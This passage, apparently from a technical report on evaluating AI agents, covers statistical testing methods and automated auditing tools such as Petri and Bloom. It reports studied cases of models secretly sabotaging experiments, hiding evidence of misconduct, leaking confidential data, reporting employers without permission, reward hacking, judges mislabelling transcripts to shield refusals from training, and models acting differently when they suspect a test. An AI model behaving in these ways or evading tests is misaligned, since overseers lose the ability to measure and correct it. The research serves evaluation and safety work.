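and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the old scheduling assistant reliably solves 150 of 200 scenarios and the new one solves 138, with 4 gained and 16 lost. Then χ² = 144/20 = 7.2, which is good evidence of a decline. A test that ignored the pairing would treat 75% and 69% as two separate samples and find no significant difference.

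The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes on each task, so it can detect a change from one success to two. It ranks the tasks by the size of the change and checks whether the improvements tend to outrank the declines. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, GPT-5 reliably solved a net 48 more tasks, and both tests showed a significant improvement. Kimi 2.5 reliably solved a net 9 more, which was not significant under McNemar's test, but its success counts rose significantly under the Wilcoxon test. Clearer instructions seem to have made Kimi succeed more often without making it reliable on many more tasks.

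### Three verdicts

A conventional software test passes or fails. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third verdict for agents, "inconclusive". The tester sets a required success rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise. With a requirement of 85% and an observed success rate of 90%, the verdict depends on the number of runs:

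| Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection. The estimate comes without a stated base rate. The formula behind it gives 100 runs only if the agent normally succeeds 95% of the time, and 190 if it normally succeeds 90% of the time. *AgentAssay* has a separate formula for comparing two versions, which requires more:

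n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Old success rate | New success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 150 |
| 90% | 80% | 215 |
| 80% | 70% | 317 |

About 100 runs of the new version are enough to distinguish 80% from 90% if the tester already knows the old version's rate precisely, for example from thousands of earlier runs.

Even 100 runs per scenario can be too expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, costing $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. But a tester needs that many runs only to detect a fall in success in each scenario separately. If an update lowers success by 10 percentage points in every scenario, the paired formula above, with W = 0.12 for both versions, requires about 205 runs of each version in total, which could be one run of each of 205 scenarios. A fall confined to one scenario takes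 many more runs to detect because it barely changes the average.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Sequential testing saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. *AgentAssay* uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the assistant handles duplicate emails correctly 90% of the time or only 80%. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run:

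- After a success, multiply by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89.
- After a failure, multiply by 0.2/0.1 = 2.
- If the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, stop and fail the assistant.
- If it falls to 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, stop and pass it.

Five failures in a row are enough to fail the assistant, and 20 successes in a row are enough to pass it. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is either 80% or 90%, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test needs. (*AgentAssay* gives 34 for the 80% case, but its own formula gives 54.) The average rises to about 80 runs if the true rate is near 85%, where the evidence favours neither 80% nor 90%.

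Repeating an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a family of methods that allow unlimited checks, and explains them as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the assistant succeeds 90% of the time. With Wald's ratio, the bettor's money is multiplied by 0.89 after each success and by 2 after each failure. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 1, so the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the bettor checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to audits in which the tester chooses each new case after seeing the earlier results.

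Bhardwaj's experiments are weak evidence for the reduction in runs that *AgentAssay* reports. Sequential testing cut the average number of runs from 100 to 22, but every agent passed every run, so the test always stopped early. Agents that sometimes fail would usually need more runs. *AgentAssay* also compares "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features of a trajectory such as its tool use, length and cost. These comparisons detected differences 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail tests detected none. But no success rate had fallen, so the pass-or-fail tests had no decline to detect. The experiments also didn't include deliberately planted faults, which would show whether the fingerprint differences mattered.

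### Rare failures

Some failures are serious even if they happen only once in a thousand runs. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit on p of about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The usual standard error estimate is misleading here because it is zero when there are no failures. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish a failure rate of zero.

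The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the assistant always deletes a colleague's booking in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. A suite of 300 randomly chosen scenarios with one run each has a 95% chance of including one of these dangerous scenarios. A suite of 30 scenarios with ten runs each has only a 26% chance, although it also has 300 runs. An oracle that misses some failures weakens the limit further.

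A tester can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on the situations where the failure could happen. Suppose the assistant only deletes bookings when no rooms are free, and 5% of real requests are made in that situation. Then 300 clean runs in that situation limit the overall rate to 1% × 5% = 0.05%. Getting the same limit from ordinary requests would take 6,000 clean runs. The calculation fails if the assistant also deletes bookings for a reason the tester hasn't considered.

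### Testing many behaviours at once

A suite that measures 20 behaviours, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report 24 comparisons in their main results, with two tests each. If none of the changes had any effect, two or three of the 48 tests would be significant by chance. Many more were significant, so most of the effects are probably real, but the borderline ones deserve less confidence.

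*AgentAssay* uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction. For m tests, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real declines harder to detect. For a suite of 50 scenarios, the strictest threshold is 0.001, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at that threshold takes about 478 runs of each version, instead of 215 without the correction.

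Testing in two stages often takes fewer runs. The tester first checks all 20 behaviours at the 5% level, then retests only the ones that failed. The retest must use new runs, because the failed behaviours were selected for their unusually bad results in the first set. If nothing has changed, the chance that at least one behaviour fails both times is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰, or about 5%. A real decline also has to be detected twice, so both stages need enough runs to detect it.

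### When to rerun the suite

A change to the model, prompt, tools or scaffold calls for new runs. A new model can affect every behaviour, so the developer should rerun the whole suite. After a change to the room-booking tool, it makes sense to do many runs of each scenario that uses the tool and one run of every other scenario, because a new tool description can also affect when the agent chooses other tools.

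Bhardwaj points out that stored runs of the old version can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs. This is only safe if the test environment, the simulated user and the judge have stayed the same. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* avoided the problem by running the old version alongside each batch of new ones. In its two sessions on the larger task set, 103 and 97 of 512 runs solved the task, a difference well within the expected noise.

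In *AgentAssay*'s opening example, an agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right department, but only 71% after the provider updates the model without notice. Developers won't know to rerun their tests after an unannounced update, so they also need to run them regularly. If the 93% rate is well established, about 20 runs a day would have a 90% chance of detecting a fall this large on the first day. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate produces a false alarm about once every three weeks, so the developer should confirm a failure with a second batch of runs before withdrawing the agent.

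## Can AI models write and run the tests?

A test for duplicate emails is fairly easy to write, because the tester can stage the duplicate and count the replies in Dana's inbox. Tendencies such as flattery, deception and self-preservation are harder to test for. The scheduling assistant might mislead its user about a room, a cost or its own mistake, and the tester has to build separate emails, files and tools for each situation and prepare for whatever the assistant does next. Somebody then has to read long transcripts, because a database query can't show whether praise was excessive.

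Hand-built tests of such tendencies are therefore few and often narrow. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) lists SHADE-Arena, which has 17 environments for testing covert sabotage, and DarkBench, which uses 110 prompts to test for bias between AI companies and their products. It also warns that tests become less useful when their contents end up in training data or when models become too capable for them.

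Newer tools divide the work among three language models. The auditor plays the user and the environment, the target is the model under test, and the judge reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. The auditor can write Dana's emails and make up the room-booking tool's replies during the run, so nobody has to build a working calendar.

### How Petri works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of this kind. The tester writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation in plain language and often names the behaviour to look for. In one of Anthropic's seeds, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. A seed for the scheduling assistant might read: "The target has replied twice to the same email from Dana. Play its user and ask how the booking went, without hinting that you know about the second reply."

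An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions and invents its tools, such as a calendar and an email search.
2. The auditor sends a message as the user. If the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
3. After each response, the auditor either continues or rolls the conversation back to try another branch. If the assistant admits to the second reply, the auditor might return to its question and add that the user is tired of mistakes.
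4. The audit stops when the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit.
5. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation.

The judge has to extract quotations before it writes a summary, which in Anthropic's experience makes it invent fewer details. Testers then sort the transcripts by score and read the most striking ones. The current version has 38 dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

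Early auditors asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or pressed the target until it gave in. Anthropic reduced these problems by rewriting the auditors' instructions, but still advised testers to write detailed seeds. The models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic situations, though good at producing variants of a human-written seed. Petri can still save a lot of time. Recreating one experiment with it took about 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic's researchers had spent more than an afternoon building the original.

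### First results and wider use

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Average scores for "misaligned behaviour" ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most often, although Kimi K2's frequent tool-call errors make its results harder to interpret.

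A model's average deception score depends partly on how many seeds give it a reason to deceive anyone. If only ten do, the other 101 will pull the average down, so a score of 0.15 doesn't mean that the model misbehaves 15% of the time. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the set to 181 seeds, describes the mix of seeds as largely arbitrary and advises reading the scores mainly as comparisons between models.

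Exploratory audits can also lead to controlled experiments. In some audits, the target discovered wrongdoing at its fictional employer and reported it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, identified four factors that might matter, and varied them one at a time. Giving the target less autonomy sharply reduced such reports. Some models reported an employer for dumping clean water in the ocean, even though the documents said this was harmless, so they seem to have responded partly to the narrative pattern.

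Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds software for evaluating AI (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic said it did so because people would see the results as more neutral if no AI developer controlled the tool. Version 3, released at the same time, lets testers adjust the auditor and the target separately and adds an option for more realistic tests.

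### Bloom's four stages

Once testers know which behaviour they want to measure, they need many scenarios that give it a chance to appear. Bloom, which version 3 of Petri incorporates, generates these from a description of the behaviour. For the scheduling assistant, the description could be "hides its own mistakes from its user". Bloom then has four stages:

1. Understanding. A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
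2. Ideation. A model invents scenarios, such as a double-booked room, a missed deadline or an email to the wrong Dana. Each includes a user, a setting and the target's instructions.
3. Rollout. A model plays the user and tools in each scenario until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns.
4. Judgment. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Another model then summarises the whole suite.

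The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7:

elicitation rate = (number of runs with a score of 7 or more) / (total number of runs).

Gupta and colleagues measured this rate in 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, sabotaging a task on instruction, self-preservation, and favouring itself when asked to judge. They generated three suites of 100 runs each for every combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in total. The rates mostly differed little between the three suites. The sabotage results are weak evidence of what a model tends to do unprompted, since the target's instructions told it to carry out the sabotage.

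Petri is suited to broad exploration and Bloom to measuring a single behaviour. The original Bloom therefore left out rollback, because rollback makes rates difficult to interpret. If a target has a 10% chance of deceiving the user in each branch and the auditor tries five independent branches, the chance that at least one contains deception is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The extra attempts help when searching for possible failures, but a measured rate would depend on how many branches the auditor tried. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used Petri with rollback switched off for this reason, so that each transcript had one branch.

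### Checking Bloom's scores

Nobody knows the true rate of flattery or deception in an ordinary model, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on Claude models that they had instructed to show one of ten quirks, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more cheerful. The judge couldn't see these instructions. With 50 runs per suite, Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the original for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the original model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

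This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency. It doesn't show that a measured rate of 20% is accurate, or that Bloom would detect a weak tendency that a model acquired in training.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.9. The comparison may also be biased towards Claude models, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

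A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. Suppose people score four transcripts 3, 5, 6 and 8, a judge scores them 5, 7, 8 and 10, and a score of 7 or higher counts as showing the behaviour. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate is 75% using the judge's scores and 25% using the human ones.

The threshold matters too. In this invented example, two assistants each have ten runs in a flattery suite:

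| Assistant | Scores | Average | Share at 6 or more | Share at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly flattering every time | Ten 6s | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Strongly flattering half the time | Five 2s, five 8s | 5 | 50% | 50% |

The first assistant looks worse at a threshold of 6 and perfect at a threshold of 7. Anthropic's experiments on reporting wrongdoing counted only scores of 9 or 10, so their rates aren't comparable with Bloom's even though both use a ten-point scale. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers see how much the results depend on the threshold.

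### From a striking transcript to a reported finding

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to look for harmful actions by current agents in simulated workplaces. They report that models secretly altered an experiment they had objected to, helped a user conceal financial misconduct, gave false labels when judging other models, and coached an employee to disclose confidential information.

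The researchers themselves wrote and revised the scenarios, ran them, and read the transcripts. They interpreted striking transcripts by considering what the model seemed to know, what else it could have done, and how it behaved in similar runs. In the misconduct scenario, for example, GPT-5.5 removed evidence of a suspicious payment from a company file. It had read enough to recognise the problem, and in another run it recognised the problem and refused to help.

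They then ran each workplace scenario 20 times per model, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never interfered secretly, although they often did so openly. The researchers had no reliable automatic judge for the coaching behaviour, because it consisted of many steps that each seemed reasonable. They described the transcripts and counted only the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company, which was a clearer act. No model did this in more than three of its 20 runs.

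Lynch and colleagues warn against using these counts to rank models. A model with 11 cases in 20 runs could have a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases could still have a rate of 14%. More importantly, the researchers had revised the sabotage scenario using tests run mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have affected other models more. The study provides strong evidence that these behaviours can occur in simulations, but only weakly indicates which developer's models are safest.

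*improving petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, an independent study by researchers in the MATS training programme, shows why the manual reading matters. The researchers ran 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, looking for code sabotage. Many transcripts that the automated checks flagged turned out to be harmless. In one, the model left out a worrying test result, but it had permission to exclude outliers and disclosed the omission in its report. In others, the auditor had nudged the model towards sabotage. The researchers found no clear case of sabotage, whereas Lynch and colleagues found 11 in 20 runs of what appears to be the same model. The two studies used different scenarios, so their results don't conflict, but they show how much a reported rate can depend on the scenario testers choose.

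### What is comparable when every target gets different inputs?

An adaptive auditor writes each message in response to the target's last one, so two targets soon receive different inputs. A tester therefore can't compare their tenth replies as a minimal pair. But if both targets face the same seeds, auditor, judge and settings, the tester can compare how they behave on average with that auditor.

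If the auditor presses harder when a target resists, the more resistant target gets a harder test. This shrinks the difference between the targets' scores, and repeating the tests doesn't correct for it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used the same 1,500 seeds for several versions of GPT-4.1 and compared the versions seed by seed. Their average scores ranged from 2.82 to 3.04 out of 10. The seeds covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind were similar. After accounting for this, the paper claimed only one difference between versions.

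Fixed suites give every target the same starting materials and events, so they are better for detecting the effect of a single changed word. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom for that purpose. However, a fixed message may make no sense if the target's previous reply was unexpected, and a suite that testers developed by studying one model may miss another model's weaknesses.

By default, Petri's auditor generated new files, tasks and opportunities for sabotage on each run, so five repeats of a seed were more like five different audits on the same topic. As a compromise, the MATS researchers had other models write a detailed blueprint in advance, with the target's instructions, its tools, the contents of its files and a plan for the auditor. Repeats then had nearly the same environment, and most of the remaining differences came from the target's own behaviour. The auditor still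 occasionally failed to follow the plan and nudged the target.

For the scheduling assistant, a tester could let an auditor explore freely until it finds a situation where the assistant hides a mistake. The tester could then keep the calendar, emails and opening request the same and run that scenario many times on each model. Lynch and colleagues recommend a similar next step for their own work, using fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour one developer.

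### How much do the auditor and its instructions matter?

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested Petri independently of its developers. They used two auditors and two targets on coding tasks, and ran 20 audits for nearly every combination. They also varied what the auditor could read before and during the audit. In one condition it had a real codebase as inspiration, and in another it had transcripts of the target working on a related benchmark. The table shows average scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks.

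| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target, Grok 4.5, could therefore score anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1. The high scores were probably due more to the benchmark's abstract than to the transcripts it came with, because giving the auditor only the abstract produced most of the increase. When the researchers used a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer had a clear effect, although the codebase still lowered scores for three of the four pairs.

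Changing the auditor's materials can also affect comparisons between targets. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and had no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 for flattery and Grok scored 3.4. When it had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok scored 5.0. The difference with the codebase could be due to chance, but a tester who ran only one condition would have thought the ranking more secure than it was. Slater and colleagues recommend a pilot with several auditors. The auditor may also refuse to run some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked many audits of harmful compliance, so the researchers had to exclude its results for that behaviour.

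Gupta and colleagues found similar effects in Bloom. They ran the same scenarios with different models and measured the difference between the original model and one they had instructed to become more cheerful. The difference was about one point when GPT-5 ran the scenarios and about six when other models did. They also ranked four Claude models on self-preference and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning that every configuration gave the same ranking. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort of the model running the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest bias in nearly every configuration, so some conclusions hold despite these changes. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* advises users to publish the full configuration with every result.

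### When a model judges its own family

Models often judge other models from the same developer. In the first Petri study, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, but its scores for most other targets showed no such difference. Four of the five judges came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models tied for first place. The gap between the best and worst models was probably too large for this bias alone to explain, but small differences near the top are less reliable.

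A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by comparing different judges of the same answers. Judges from other families gave Qwen's answers an average of 54.4% support against competing answers, while the Qwen judge gave them 62.0%. The difference of 7.6 percentage points is the same-family preference. All four families tested showed such a preference, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Simply comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have given 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also the strongest. The judges were older open models comparing pairs of short answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agent transcripts.

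Hiding a model's name from the judge may not reduce bias much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that it removed only about 8% of the bias. *Section 4b*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's assessment, reports that telling the model that Claude had written a transcript changed the scores it gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This is reassuring, but the test measures only the effect of the name. A judge could still favour familiar wording or behaviour without being told who wrote the transcript.

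The false labels that Lynch and colleagues found are a more serious problem. The researchers gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. One version of the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude judges then gave the wrong label in 62 to 86% of calls, compared with 1 to 14% for four judges from other developers. When the prompt said instead that a "compliant" label would help train out these refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

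Telling the judges how the label would be used clearly influenced their verdicts. It is less clear that they favoured their own model family, because the transcripts also concerned issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. A fairer comparison would include the same refusals by other developers' models. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 76% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose one. Testers can reduce the risk by leaving the consequences of a verdict out of the judge's prompt, using judges from several developers, and checking a sample by hand.

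The judge's model family matters less when the behaviour is obvious. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), judges from three model families all identified the cheating in five runs where researchers had already found it. All 120 of their verdicts on other runs were that the run was clean. Agreement is harder on flattery, where the judge has to decide how much praise is too much.

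## Do agents behave in tests as they do in real use?

A scenario can predict an agent's real behaviour badly even when it has well-chosen inputs, a fair judge and plenty of runs. The agent may recognise the test and behave differently. The simulated people and tools may differ from the real ones. The scenario may also have leaked into the model's training data, so that the agent has in effect practised it.

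### How recognition distorts a score

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share s of test runs and a share u of real ones. Let m₁ be its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test, and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, then

rate in real use − rate in tests = (s − u)(m₀ − m₁).

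An agent's ability to recognise tests therefore misleads the tester only if the agent suspects a test more often during tests than during real use, and behaves differently when it does. In an invented example, the scheduling assistant deletes a colleague's booking in 10% of the runs it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. It would delete bookings in 9.5% of real sessions but only 0.1% of test runs, so a tester would have a 74% chance of seeing no deletions in 300 test runs.

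### How often do agents suspect a test?

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reported that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Earlier figures were much lower. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

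These numbers come from different scenarios, so they don't measure a trend. Comparisons by a single developer are better evidence of one. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 stated a suspicion that it was being tested. The model may have gone on to reject that possibility in some runs, and the figure doesn't show whether suspicion changed its behaviour. The high rate also makes any change harder to measure, because only about eight of 200 runs would contain no stated suspicion, which is too few to estimate m₀.

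A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave whole conversations by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen that goes outside the scenario's story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Replayed" conversations start with real users' messages and end with a newly generated reply.

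| Conversations | Classified as a test | States it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

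The reward-hacking tests were completely recognisable, yet GPT-5.2 rarely stated that it was in an alignment test. Its reasoning may have covered only the grading, or it may not have considered the matter while working on the task. The classifier's task was easier because it was given the question directly, along with the complete conversation. The first column therefore shows what the model can recognise, and the other two show what it tends to consider unprompted.

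Real use can look like a test too. Most of the real conversations that the classifier mislabelled as tests seem to have involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which all nine models overestimated how often they were in a test.

### Does suspicion change conduct?

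The best way to find out is to change whether a model suspects it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, removing awareness of the test raised the rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, and adding it lowered the rate. In the same study, training OpenAI's o3 model against such conduct cut its covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model's awareness of tests more explicit, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

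Editing the text can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos Preview behaved as if it recognised tests without leaving any trace of this in its reasoning. Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's internal activity during the run. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a machine-written reference page and so a weak source, reports that suppressing the internal features linked to test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more. As a control, researchers need to suppress unrelated features just as strongly, because interfering with a model's internals can itself disrupt behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models' internals to run such tests.

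Suspecting a test can also make an agent's conduct look worse than it is in real use. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' results on a test called "Respecting Warnings" with their behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5% of real sessions.

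The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may help to explain this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. For example, the room-booking tool might return the note "Do not book Room A without the manager's permission". An assistant that mistakes the note for a planted attack will ignore it and book the room. However, the guesses were not assigned at random. Some warnings may have looked more like attacks, and those cases may also have been harder for other reasons.

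Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of the largest gap, 37.4 points. The share of cases in which a model said it suspected a test differed by at most 79 points between tests and real use. By the formula above, suspicion would have to lower success by at least 47 points to produce that gap, unless the models suspected tests much more often than they said. Hsu and Arnesen say they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

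### Realism win rate

Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Task-driven awareness comes from the request itself, as when a company asks a model to help train its own replacement. Environment-driven awareness comes from details that look wrong, such as an overly convenient tool or a user whose messages don't sound like a real user's. Testers can fix the environment, but changing the task may remove the thing they want to test. Task-driven awareness also distorts a test less if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

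Souly and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a simulated environment when the tasks were ordinary. They took tasks from their own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them in a simulated version of Claude Code. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models could still identify the scenarios about sabotaging safety research as tests, which suggests that they recognised those from the task.

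Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned this kind of comparison into a metric. A judge compares a test transcript with each of a set of real ones, and

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real one) / (all pairs).

A judge that can't tell them apart would give a rate of about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues used the metric on Petri audits. In each of their five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug without changing the tests, which included one that no honest fix could pass. They ran ten audits of each scenario, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. When they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

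This is some evidence that the most obvious signs of a test weren't causing Sonnet 4.5 to hide a strong tendency to cheat on these tasks. It isn't evidence that suspicion has no effect, because at 32.8% the judge still identified the test in two thirds of pairs. The experiment therefore compared very recognisable audits with fairly recognisable ones, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. The experiment was also small, with 50 audits in each set. If about half the audits contained reward hacking, the 95% interval for the difference between the sets would extend about 20 percentage points either way. In a similar experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, more realistic audits produced slightly more hacking, again with wide margins of error.

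The win rate also measures what a judge can tell when comparing two finished transcripts, which may differ from what the target suspected during the run. It depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. One of the two sets consisted of 25 Claude Code sessions by a single researcher, and the other mixed ten such sessions with 20 unusual or harmful chats.

A low win rate can result from an unusual task rather than a poor simulation. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. When the judge compared real conversations with each other, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests.

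### Petri's realism tools

Petri 2.0 added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target and returns any that look implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions, adding names, places and background so the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together cut stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the revised seeds by 21.7%. The effect on unstated awareness is unknown, since Anthropic refined the changes by checking models' statements.

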